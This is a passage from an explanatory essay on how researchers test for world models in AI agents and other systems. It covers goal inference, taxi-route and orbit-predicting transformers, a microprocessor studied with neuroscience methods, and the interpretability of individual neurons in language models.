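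Cifuentes also reduced the range of goals the agent has to master. An alternative such as "at most 3 openings in ten pushes" covers 176 sequences of openings and failures. Goals with just two sequences, such as one opening or four failures in a row, are enough to recover the probabilities, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n.

### Agents that know only parts of the world

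No realistic agent is equally good at everything. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent whose actions depend only on the goal and the current state will exceed any failure rate below 1 once its goals are deep enough. Small shortfalls compound, so if each stage of a plan goes 99 per cent as well as it could, a hundred stages together go only about 37 per cent as well as they could. This is consistent with the original theorem, which fixes a maximum depth, but the theorem's assumption becomes more demanding as that depth grows.

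Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, using only goals whose success depends on that transition. They also derive a different limit on the error, which is smaller than the original when δ is low and the goals are moderately deep. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the new limit is about 0.04 at n = 101, compared with 0.075 for the original. But part of the new limit doesn't shrink with depth, so at n = 1,001 it is still about 0.03, while the original has fallen to 0.024.

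To certify a transition in this way, the tester must already have a trustworthy value for P, perhaps from a simulator or past records. The tester can therefore use the procedure to find out which parts of the world an agent knows, but not to discover new facts about the world.

Lu and colleagues tried this in a maze with 625 cells. The agent planned nearly optimal routes to a key and a door placed at transitions that had passed the test. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. Averaging the scores from the two tasks would have hidden this difference.

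There is also a proof that if an agent performs badly on a set of goals, someone can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as good. A robot that wrongly assumes the stiff door opens 70 per cent of the time will answer the questions about ten pushes as a perfect robot would if P were 0.7. An observer who assumes the robot is competent will therefore infer the wrong value of P. Similarly, a sequence model trained on taxi routes can give good directions that imply an incoherent street map.

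### What the recovered model leaves open

Suppose an engineer built the door robot as a lookup table. For the goals about ten pushes, the table would contain "more than k" for k = 0, 1 and 2, and "at most k" for every k from 3 to 10. These entries imply that P lies between about 0.26 and 0.35, so the table contains information about the door in the sense the theorem requires. But nothing in the table predicts what the door will do or uses a prediction to plan. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved only that the policy encodes a model of the environment, not that the agent plans with it or knows anything in a deeper sense.

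The method can also miss things that an agent knows. An agent might have an excellent model but plan so badly with it that it fails to meet the theorem's standard. Researchers who examined its internal activity might find a model that its choices don't reveal.

Oiling the door would distinguish the lookup table from a robot that keeps re-estimating P, but the theorem covers only environments whose probabilities stay fixed. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt covers agents that can adapt to changed environments, which need to know more than agents in a fixed one. For example, a robot may predict perfectly that flipping a switch starts a lamp and a fan together without knowing whether the fan draws its power through the lamp. This doesn't matter until someone removes the lamp and the robot has to predict whether the fan will still start.

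Richens and colleagues hope that people will one day extract world models from AI systems that understand some environment better than they do, and use those models to check whether the systems' plans are safe. However, establishing an agent's failure rate requires comparing it with the best possible agent, and in a poorly understood environment nobody knows how well that agent would do. An agent that succeeds almost every time must be close to the best possible, since no agent can succeed more than 100 per cent of the time. But on some of the most informative questions, the two alternatives are about equally likely, and even the best possible agent succeeds only about half the time.

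### When the goal is unknown

The method also relies on knowing the agent's goal. Richens and colleagues compare it with two familiar tasks. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model of the environment, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a model of the environment. Their method infers a model of the environment from the policy and the goal.

If two of the three are missing, the agent's choices can be misleading. Suppose the robot can aim for the door to open or to stay shut on a single push, and it chooses to aim for the door to stay shut. If it wants to achieve that aim, it presumably thinks the door usually stays shut, but if it wants to miss, it presumably thinks the door usually opens.

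Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the problem remains even for an observer who knows the environment and the agent's entire policy. They model an agent as a reward function, R, which represents what it wants, and a planner, p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer knows the policy, π, and has to find p and R such that p(R) = π. For every possible R, some planner produces this policy, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any goal.

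One of their examples is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice has to call or fold, and she calls. Two explanations fit:

| What Alice wants | How she judges the hand | What she expects | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| To win money | By the cards | To win | Calls |
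| To let Bob win, because she is attracted to him | By Bob's confidence | To lose | Calls |

In the first explanation Alice reads the situation correctly, while in the second she wants the opposite and misjudges her chances, so both lead to the same choices. Someone who could inspect the procedure she follows might see whether it uses the cards or Bob's manner, as long as they could tell what its parts stood for.

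Watching Alice play other hands would help in practice, especially if she sometimes knew Bob's cards, but only because we assume that people act fairly sensibly on what they know. Without that assumption, no further observation could distinguish an agent with the goal R and the planner p from one that has the opposite goal and always does what p would do for the opposite of its own goal, because the two behave identically in every situation.

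Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation makes the problem worse. Applying the planner p to the reward function R produces the policy π, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. Some absurd explanations come very close to this minimum, such as that the agent wants nothing and just follows π, or that it is perfectly rational and wants, at each moment, to do whatever π prescribes. The opposite-goal explanation is also about as simple as the true one, since it only adds two minus signs.

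A sensible account of a person is likely to be more complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what these people want would have to specify the size of every such bias. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of their argument is qualitative, because nobody has precisely defined what makes an explanation reasonable.

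They infer that, because people often agree about one another's wants and mistakes, people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Dennett's intentional stance includes such an assumption, since it treats the agent as rational from the start.

An observer can still measure Alice's competence by counting how often she wins money, without knowing whether she wants to. But the observer can't tell from the count whether a loss was a mistake, and may need to know that to predict how she will play when the stakes or the opponent change.

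### Disputes over measuring goal-directedness

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can objectively measure whether a system is directed towards a goal. One measure they criticise, which MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024, tests how well an agent's behaviour fits the hypothesis that the agent is maximising a given quantity. A mouse that heads for the cheese at every turn in a maze scores high for wanting cheese, and one that wanders at random scores low.

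Rajcic and Søgaard point out that if the maze contains no cheese, a mouse searching for it looks the same as one that is wandering. The measure then gives every mouse a score of zero, because nothing a mouse does can affect how much cheese it gets. This avoids calling the wandering mouse goal-directed, but it also misses the searching mouse's goal.

Their broader objection is that the mouse's path through the original maze doesn't show how finely to describe its goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow or an end to its hunger, and all of these predict the same path. They also object that the measure treats the mouse as the only decision-maker. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

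Looking inside the agent may not reveal its goal either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that goals can't be read from weights, since, as Rajcic and Søgaard concede, other classifiers might have succeeded. But different internal arrangements can produce the same behaviour, so a method that recognises a goal in one system may miss it in another.

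The objection about fineness shows that "Does the mouse want cheese?" has no definite answer until someone says what would count as wanting it. More precise questions can still have objective answers. An experimenter can replace the cheese with a yellow block, offer a different cheese or feed the mouse beforehand, and anyone can check how the mouse responds. The observer chooses only which questions to ask, as Virgo and colleagues found with the beliefs of a thermostat. The objection is still right that the list of possible refinements never ends, and that every interpretation of the results depends on some assumption about how sensibly the mouse pursues what it wants.

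Rajcic and Søgaard accept such measures as practical tools if users state the assumptions behind them. For AI systems, they recommend watching how agents behave in realistic simulations instead of trying to detect particular goals, though they admit that people may later use the systems in ways the simulations did not cover.

The theorem on general agents avoids both difficulties because the observer gives the agent each goal as an instruction, written as a logical formula that specifies exactly which states count toward the goal. An experimenter can't instruct a mouse this way. To recover the mouse's model of a maze, the experimenter would have to rely on food and other rewards, and would first have to decide what the mouse wanted.

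## A sequence model trained on New York taxi routes

Giving good directions in a city seems to require a map of it. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested this with programs that learned to navigate Manhattan from written routes alone. The programs almost always gave legal turns, but other tests suggested that they had no coherent street map. (The theorem on general agents doesn't rule this out, since it covers only agents that succeed at a wide range of goals.)

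### Learning from routes

The researchers took the pick-up and drop-off points of Manhattan taxi rides from early 2014 and matched them to a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They then generated routes and wrote each one as a sequence: the starting point, the destination, a compass direction for every move, and an end marker. There were three sets of training routes:

- 2.9 million shortest routes between the two ends of a ride
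- 31 million "noisy" shortest routes, for which the researchers first lengthened streets at random, as traffic might
- 91 million random routes, which start anywhere, take a random street at each intersection and count wherever they stop as the destination

A separate model learned from each set by predicting the next item in the sequence, without being given the map. The models were small versions of the transformer networks used in chatbots. The one trained on the shortest routes had 89 million parameters, and the other two had 1.5 billion each.

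On ordinary trips with a new start and destination, the models produced a valid route 96 to 99 per cent of the time, and the shortest-route model found the shortest route in 97 per cent of cases. The turn with the highest predicted probability was legal almost every time.

However, a high rate of legal moves can mean very little. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

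### Two tests on four intersections

Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer continuations. They relied on the classic result that two histories in a formal language lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are legal after both.

Suppose four intersections form a grid, with A and B in the north, C below A, and D below B, and two-way streets run along all four sides. A taxi that starts at A can reach D by going east and then south, or south and then east. If the trip's destination is the same, every continuation that is legal after one of these histories is legal after the other. The compression test checks whether a model treats one intersection as two, for example by allowing "north, west" after the first history but not after the second.

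Suppose that roadworks close the street between A and C. From A, "east, west" brings the taxi back to A, while "east, south, west" takes it to C. East is the only legal move from either place, so a test of the next move can't show whether the model distinguishes them. But "east, south" is legal only from A, and "east, north" only from C. The distinction test checks whether the model uses such continuations to separate the two places.

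The researchers counted a move as allowed if the model gave it a probability above 1 per cent. For the compression test, they generated 30 complete continuations after one history and checked whether the model allowed every move in them after the other history. The model failed if it disallowed any move. The distinction test has two scores. Recall is the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the model also uses to tell the places apart, and precision is the share of continuations the model uses this way that truly distinguish them. A model with a perfect map would score 1 on every measure.

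| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-route model told different places apart almost perfectly, but in half the cases it failed to treat the same place the same way. Rare failures on individual moves could produce this result, so it doesn't mean the model was lost half the time. Thirty continuations of 50 moves contain 1,500 moves, and if each had an independent one in 2,000 chance of falling below the threshold, the model would pass only 47 per cent of the time. The result also depends on the threshold. In a smaller run with a threshold of one in 10,000, the model scored 0.79 on compression and still had a recall of 0.97.

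The distinction test also seems harsh on the models that learned from shortest routes. Someone with a perfect map who always took the shortest route would reject many legal moves because they lengthen the trip, which would lower their score. The compression test avoids this because the best route onward from an intersection doesn't depend on how the taxi got there. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) requires that the model never continue a valid sequence with an illegal move, a standard such a driver could meet.

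### Impossible streets

The researchers also drew the map that each model's routes implied. They asked for routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections, many of them further apart than those in the usual test trips. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could. When a route included an illegal move, the algorithm added whichever new street let it follow as much of the remaining route as possible.

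The random-route model's map contained streets that were labelled north-west but ran east, and others that would need flyovers to cross the streets below. To test whether random errors could explain this, the researchers took correct routes and mislabelled random moves at the model's error rate. The map built from these routes looked much more like Manhattan. So the model's errors were not random, although their systematic cause might have been something other than a bad map.

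### What detours removed

The most practical test was an intervention. As a model gave directions, the researchers sometimes replaced its chosen move with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The percentages of valid routes were:

| Chance of a detour at each move | Shortest | Noisy shortest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99 | 96 | 99 |
| 1% | 69 | 52 | 99 |
| 10% | 8 | 3 | 100 |
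| 50% | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 | 74 |

The random-route model's success at the 75 per cent level fell to 51 per cent when the researchers forced the legal move it rated least likely instead of a random one.

The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 moves. If each move has a 1 per cent chance of a detour, roughly 68 per cent of routes this long would have none, which is close to the shortest-route model's success rate of 69 per cent. A single detour apparently made the model fail in most cases.

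On ordinary trips, the model could rely on a regularity in the routes without representing it. A taxi following a shortest route is always at a reasonable point between its start and its destination, and its last few moves have all brought it closer. The model might handle such trips with only a rough estimate of direction and some knowledge of which moves tend to follow which. A detour puts the taxi at an intersection that no efficient route between those two points would pass through, after a series of moves unlike any in the training data.

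Random routes lack this regularity. They pass through each intersection on the way to many different destinations and after many kinds of pointless moves, so a detour was much like the routes in the random-route model's training data. That model also had the most data, but this probably isn't the main reason for its advantage. The noisy-route model had a much larger network than the shortest-route model and was trained on ten times as many routes, yet it handled detours no better.

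Models trained on the board game Othello showed the same pattern. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the moves with random legal ones, a model trained on championship games completed 5 per cent of games legally, while one trained on artificially generated games completed 97 per cent.

The coherence tests, maps and detours used only the models' outputs, including, as in the attack on KataGo, the probabilities of individual moves. This finer black-box description exposed weaknesses that did not show in the success rates. An older kind of test, which examined the models' internal activity, had not exposed them either. The researchers trained a simple classifier to read the taxi's current intersection from that activity, and it was right more than 90 per cent of the time for all three models.

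### Inside the random-route model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-route model's internal structure in more detail and concluded that it does contain a faithful map. They averaged the model's activity over many visits to each intersection to find a pattern for it. With these patterns, they could identify the taxi's position at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of intersections.

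The researchers then checked whether the model uses this information. When the taxi was one move from its destination, they replaced the pattern for its current intersection with the pattern for another intersection that was also one move away, but in a different direction. For 94 per cent of the intersections tested, the model usually chose the move that would have been right from the substituted intersection.

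According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model's illegal moves come mainly from losing track of its position. The model's patterns for thousands of intersections overlap, so when the signal for the right one is weak, a wrong one can influence the next move. Well over half of the illegal moves on the random pairs occurred at least 60 moves into a route with at least 20 still to go, but only 0.1 per cent of positions in ordinary routes meet both conditions. Because these errors depend on the situation and on which intersections the model confuses, a map reconstructed from its moves could look strange even though the map stored in the model is sound.

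A low compression score does not necessarily mean that the model has lost track of its location. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of histories, of which 94 failed the compression test. In every pair, the model's activity placed both histories at the same, correct intersection. The failures arose later, during long continuations. When they kept the histories fixed and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

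Their explanation is convincing for the illegal moves but seems incomplete for the other failures. Strengthening the correct position signal after every move raised the share of routes without an illegal move from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. But success with adversarial detours rose only from 63 to 72 per cent, and the compression score only from 0.52 to 0.69.

The other two models don't have such a map. By the same measure of accuracy, only 13 per cent of intersections passed in the shortest-route model and 17 per cent in the noisy-route model. Both did have an internal "compass" that pointed towards the destination and affected their moves, which fits the idea that a sense of direction had been enough for ordinary routes. The outside tests had therefore correctly ranked the random-route model well above the other two, but they could not show whether a failure came from a bad map or from errors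 in using a good one.

Changing the training method may help. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, proposed training a model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next item. Beckmann and colleagues compared two smaller random-route models, the first trained this way and the second not. They could read the connections between intersections correctly 95 per cent of the time in the first and 82 per cent in the second. The first model's compression score was only slightly higher, at 0.56 against 0.52.

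### Planets without a law of force

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned from streets to planets. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which allowed accurate predictions of where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers wanted to know whether a model that could predict orbits had also learned something like Newton's law.

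Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it further on a small sample of true forces to predict the rest, but it predicted them poorly.

In a larger version of the experiment, the researchers searched for the formula that best described the model's predicted forces. A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so they supplied two true forces for each test orbit to set the scale. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. A simple statistical method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

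The researchers also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three general-purpose language models from 2025 that far stronger models have since replaced. Most of the models' force estimates were poor too, though the prompt didn't label the numbers as forces.

*When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives an example of how accurate prediction can fail to identify the law of force. An object circles a fixed centre at a distance of 1 and a speed of 1, so its acceleration towards the centre is 1. The pull could weaken with the square of the distance, as in Newton's law, or grow in proportion to the distance, as with a spring. Both laws predict the same position at every moment, so even an endless, perfect recording of the orbit would not be enough to determine which law holds. Releasing the object from rest at a distance of 2 would be enough, because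 its initial acceleration would be 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second.

Someone who had watched the taxi models only on ordinary trips would likewise not have known which of them could recover from a detour, because all three completed at least 96 per cent of those trips. With explanatory knowledge of the models, that person could have told which ones would recover.

The simulated solar systems contained orbits of many shapes, so they provided evidence for Newton's law that the single circle did not. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the model had not learned the law. They attribute part of the failure to how the 2025 study encoded its data. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval an unrelated code, so the model had to learn which positions were close together, and it learned this only roughly.

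In a simpler simulation, Liu and colleagues gave transformers a planet's coordinates as ordinary numbers and varied how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, a model internally encoded the dimensions of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly but the gravitational force less precisely. The reverse was true with only two positions, which are enough to apply Newton's law over a short step. Someone who knew that law could work out the planet's new path if the sun's mass suddenly doubled, but someone who could only continue ellipses would keep predicting the old one. On undisturbed orbits, however, the 100-position model was more accurate, so choosing between the models by their accuracy there would have favoured the one that encoded force less precisely.

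## A microprocessor studied with the methods of neuroscience

Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate street map inside a taxi model, although the model's directions had suggested it had none. Results like this encourage the hope that anyone with full access to an agent's internal structure will understand the agent. Many neuroscientists expect large enough recordings and good enough software to reveal how the brain processes information. This expectation is hard to test, because nobody knows the right answer for any brain.

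In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the standard methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understand. The chip ran early home computers and the Atari games console.

The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding the numbers held in two registers, which are small stores inside the chip. The addition is done by a circuit called an adder, which consists of smaller adders for single binary digits. These are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors acting as switches. Students of electrical engineering learn this hierarchy, and Jonas and Kording wanted to see how much of it they could recover with their methods.

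### A complete wiring diagram

The Visual6502 project had already dissolved the chip's casing in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the connections between 3,510 transistors. The team then wrote a simulator that calculates the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. It produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second of simulated activity, and experimenters can alter any part of the simulated chip.

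Jonas and Kording ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* on the simulated chip and treated them as three behaviours of an animal. The chip started each game and ran it for ten simulated seconds. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow.

Complete data about a system can fall far short of understanding it. The simulator predicts everything the chip does, but someone could run it without learning that the chip contains an adder, much as Nozick's Martians could predict a stockbroker's movements without knowing that he was placing an order. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), prompted partly by the chip study, therefore requires a summary that is both short and faithful to the system, which rules out storing a simulation of the whole system.

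*Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics*, an earlier paper by the same two researchers, applied an algorithm for sorting neurons into types to the part of the chip that contains three of its registers. The algorithm grouped transistors by their connections. One group turned out to store data from one tick of the chip's clock to the next, others mostly inverted signals, and another controlled the traffic between the registers and a shared set of wires.

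This was a success, but the people who described the groups already knew the circuit. The chip has only one physical type of transistor, yet a newcomer might take the groups for different kinds of component, like the many kinds of neuron in a brain. The same wiring also runs all three games, so it contains nothing about *Donkey Kong*.

### Disabling one transistor at a time

Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording applied this method to the microprocessor by forcing every transistor, one at a time, to stay on and checking whether each game still drew its first picture.

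| Effect of the damage | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

No transistor is specialised for a game. Each helps with some simple operation, such as addition, that any program might use. This makes the 186 transistors whose loss stopped only one game the most misleading result, because the usual reasoning would label some of them "Donkey Kong transistors" and others "Space Invaders transistors".

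To see how such a transistor could seem specialised, suppose that damage to the adder makes the highest of its eight binary digits always come out as 0. That digit is worth 128, so sums below 128 are still correct. The chip adds 60 and 50 to get 110, but it adds 100 and 60 to get 32 instead of 160. A game whose sums all stay below 128 while it starts up will run normally, and one that needs a larger sum may crash. The damage affects the two games differently only because they add different numbers.

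For the same reason, the 1,565 transistors whose loss had no effect may be essential to a fourth game or to later stages of these three.

Intervention was much more informative in the experiments on *E. coli*, which tested a specific prediction about the effect of changing one enzyme. Jonas and Kording had no such prediction to test, and whether a game starts is a crude measure of a chip that performs many operations. They suggest that the damage would have revealed more if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. An experimenter could write a program that makes a chip do this, but it is very difficult to find a behaviour that uses only one function of a brain.

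### Patterns in the activity

Neuroscientists also record how often a neuron fires in response to different stimuli and plot the results as a tuning curve. A neuron that fires most when an animal sees a vertical line, for example, may be involved in detecting vertical lines. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a firing, and compared its firing rate with the brightness of the pixel most recently displayed on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but Jonas and Kording knew that the five they singled out had no direct role in setting the pixel's brightness.

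Transistor activity probably correlates with pixel brightness because both differ between stages of a game. For instance, if a game shows a dark screen while it fills its memory, the transistors involved will appear to respond to dark pixels.

The researchers then looked for correlations among 64 transistors. Most pairs were only very weakly correlated, which misleadingly suggested that the transistors worked independently. A model that treated them as independent made badly wrong predictions of how often many of them would switch together.

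An adder shows how this can happen. The lowest digit of a binary sum is 1 when exactly one of the two incoming digits is 1. If the incoming digits are random, the result is uncorrelated with either of them, so someone checking the three wires that carry these digits in pairs would find no relationship, even though the two inputs completely determine the result. Checking all three wires together would reveal the relationship, because they never all carry a 1, while independent wires would do so in one case out of eight.

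Populations of neurons also combine weak pairwise correlations with strong overall coordination, and researchers often hope to learn from this pattern how neurons interact. But the chip produces much the same statistics with very simple interactions, so the statistics cannot reliably show what kind of interaction produced them.

Some analyses did pick out real features of the chip. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six underlying signals, two closely matched the chip's clock and another matched the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. They could recognise these matches only because they had a list of 25 known signals to compare the six with.

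They also tested whether past activity in one region of the chip helped predict later activity in another, a method neuroscientists use to infer which brain areas influence which. It correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that collects the results of arithmetic. For *Pitfall*, it also wrongly indicated that the accumulator does not affect the other registers. Because both findings came from the same procedure, someone who didn't know the chip would have had no reason to trust one more than the other.

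### Marr's three levels

Jonas and Kording judged these results by a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr set out in 1982, drawing on work with Tomaso Poggio. Marr held that fully understanding an information-processing system requires understanding it at three levels. The computational level is what the system computes and what problem this solves. The algorithmic level is the procedure it uses, including how it represents the information. The implementation level is the material that carries out the procedure.

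For an adder, the computation is the sum of two numbers. The procedure is to add the binary digits column by column from the right, carrying a 1 whenever a column comes to 2 or more. To add 5 (0101 in binary) and 3 (0011), the adder writes 0 and carries 1 in each of the first three columns, then writes the last carried 1 in the fourth, giving 1000, or 8. The material is a set of transistors, though brass wheels could carry out the same procedure.

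The bacterium's receptor system fits the same scheme. Its procedure is to accumulate past errors, and its material includes methyl groups.

The wiring diagram and the recordings describe the chip's material in great detail, but the procedure, together with a statement of what it computes, best explains the chip's competence. Someone who knows that the chip adds column by column can work out which sums will go wrong if the highest digit fails, and so which programs are at risk. With only the recordings, they would have to simulate the damaged chip on one program after another. Other questions, such as how fast the chip can run or what will happen if it overheats, depend on the material and require Dennett's physical stance.

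The procedure inside the chip doesn't explain why *Donkey Kong* appears on the screen. The game is a program that comes from outside the chip and is part of the chip's environment. A programmer needs only a manual that lists what each instruction does to the registers and memory to write such a program. This manual is a black-box description of the chip, and it explains far more about the games than a record of every transistor does.

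### Whether a chip is a fair test

Many neuroscientists would question whether the brain resembles a microprocessor closely enough for the comparison to matter. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports several differences, some from the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski. A brain has so much redundancy that other circuits can often take over from damaged ones. It may respond differently to the same situation at different times. A chip can run any number of programs without changing, whereas in Sejnowski's view the brain's software is its hardware, and learning changes its connections. Brains also evolved, while a small team designed the 6502 in a few years.

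The main weakness of the comparison with brains is that a processor's software is separate from its hardware. The search for a "Donkey Kong transistor" was bound to fail because the game is stored outside the chip, whereas an animal's skills depend on its own neural connections. Brain regions may also be more specialised than parts of the chip, so tuning could reveal more about a neuron's role than about a transistor's. Jonas and Kording accept that generalising from processors to brains requires caution.

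Most of the other differences should make the chip easier to study than a brain. It has one type of transistor, far fewer parts and no randomness, and the experimenters could record and manipulate all of it. Redundancy makes damage to a brain harder to interpret, because a part may have an important role even if the animal copes without it. The study doesn't prove that these methods fail on brains, but they produced brain-like tuning curves, correlations and rhythms from a chip without revealing how it works. Finding such patterns in a brain is therefore weak evidence that anyone understands it.

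Jonas and Kording used fairly standard techniques, and better methods might recover more. They propose methods that search explicitly for a hierarchy or combine data from several different processors. They also think better theories would help, since someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. The researchers who examined the taxi model had this advantage, because they knew a navigator might keep track of its current intersection.

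Starting from a theory is also difficult, because the number of possible theories of the brain is enormous. Jonas and Kording point out that researchers who guess and test theories may eventually find the right one if the brain is fairly simple, but may never find it if the brain is more complex.

### Readable neurons in artificial networks

Researchers have the same complete access to an artificial neural network as to the simulated chip. Each neuron in the network outputs a number calculated from its inputs, and for years most neurons seemed impossible to interpret. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks save space by using the same neurons for unrelated concepts, an idea known as superposition.

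Cammarata, who had helped to establish this view, argued against it in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The essay reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, and estimates from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90 per cent of these outputs have one main job and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

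In 2023, a project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable in GPT-2 XL, an older model, but thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures are not directly comparable. For a closer comparison, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL. The exact share depends on what counts as one meaning.

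Work published by Anthropic supports part of this. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of sampled cases. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested written descriptions of neurons. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. They acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

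A readable neuron is more informative than a transistor because it has a role that someone can name and test, but a list of roles doesn't explain how a model reaches its answers. In one of Shone and Dunlap's examples, a neuron makes a language model more likely to answer "John", whether the model is naming John the Ripper (a password-cracking program) or the evangelist who wrote the fourth Gospel. Knowing this helps to predict the effect of switching the neuron off. It doesn't explain how the model works out that the answer to either question is "John", which depends on the neurons that feed into this one. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these generally represent related concepts.

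According to Hindustan Times, Neel Nanda, an AI researcher at Google DeepMind, similarly worries that a neuron with a harmless meaning could contribute to a harmful plan when it fires together with another. The number of neurons to consider also grows with the size of the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active per word or word fragment for its predictions to stay almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5 per cent of its neurons and the smallest needed 37.9 per cent, but the largest needed about twenty times as many in total.

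If the new findings hold up, researchers will have a much better starting point for explaining a network's competence than Jonas and Kording had with unlabelled transistors. They would still need to learn how the neurons work together and which features of the environment the result relies on. Researchers have looked inside KataGo, for example, but have not yet explained why it misjudges rings.
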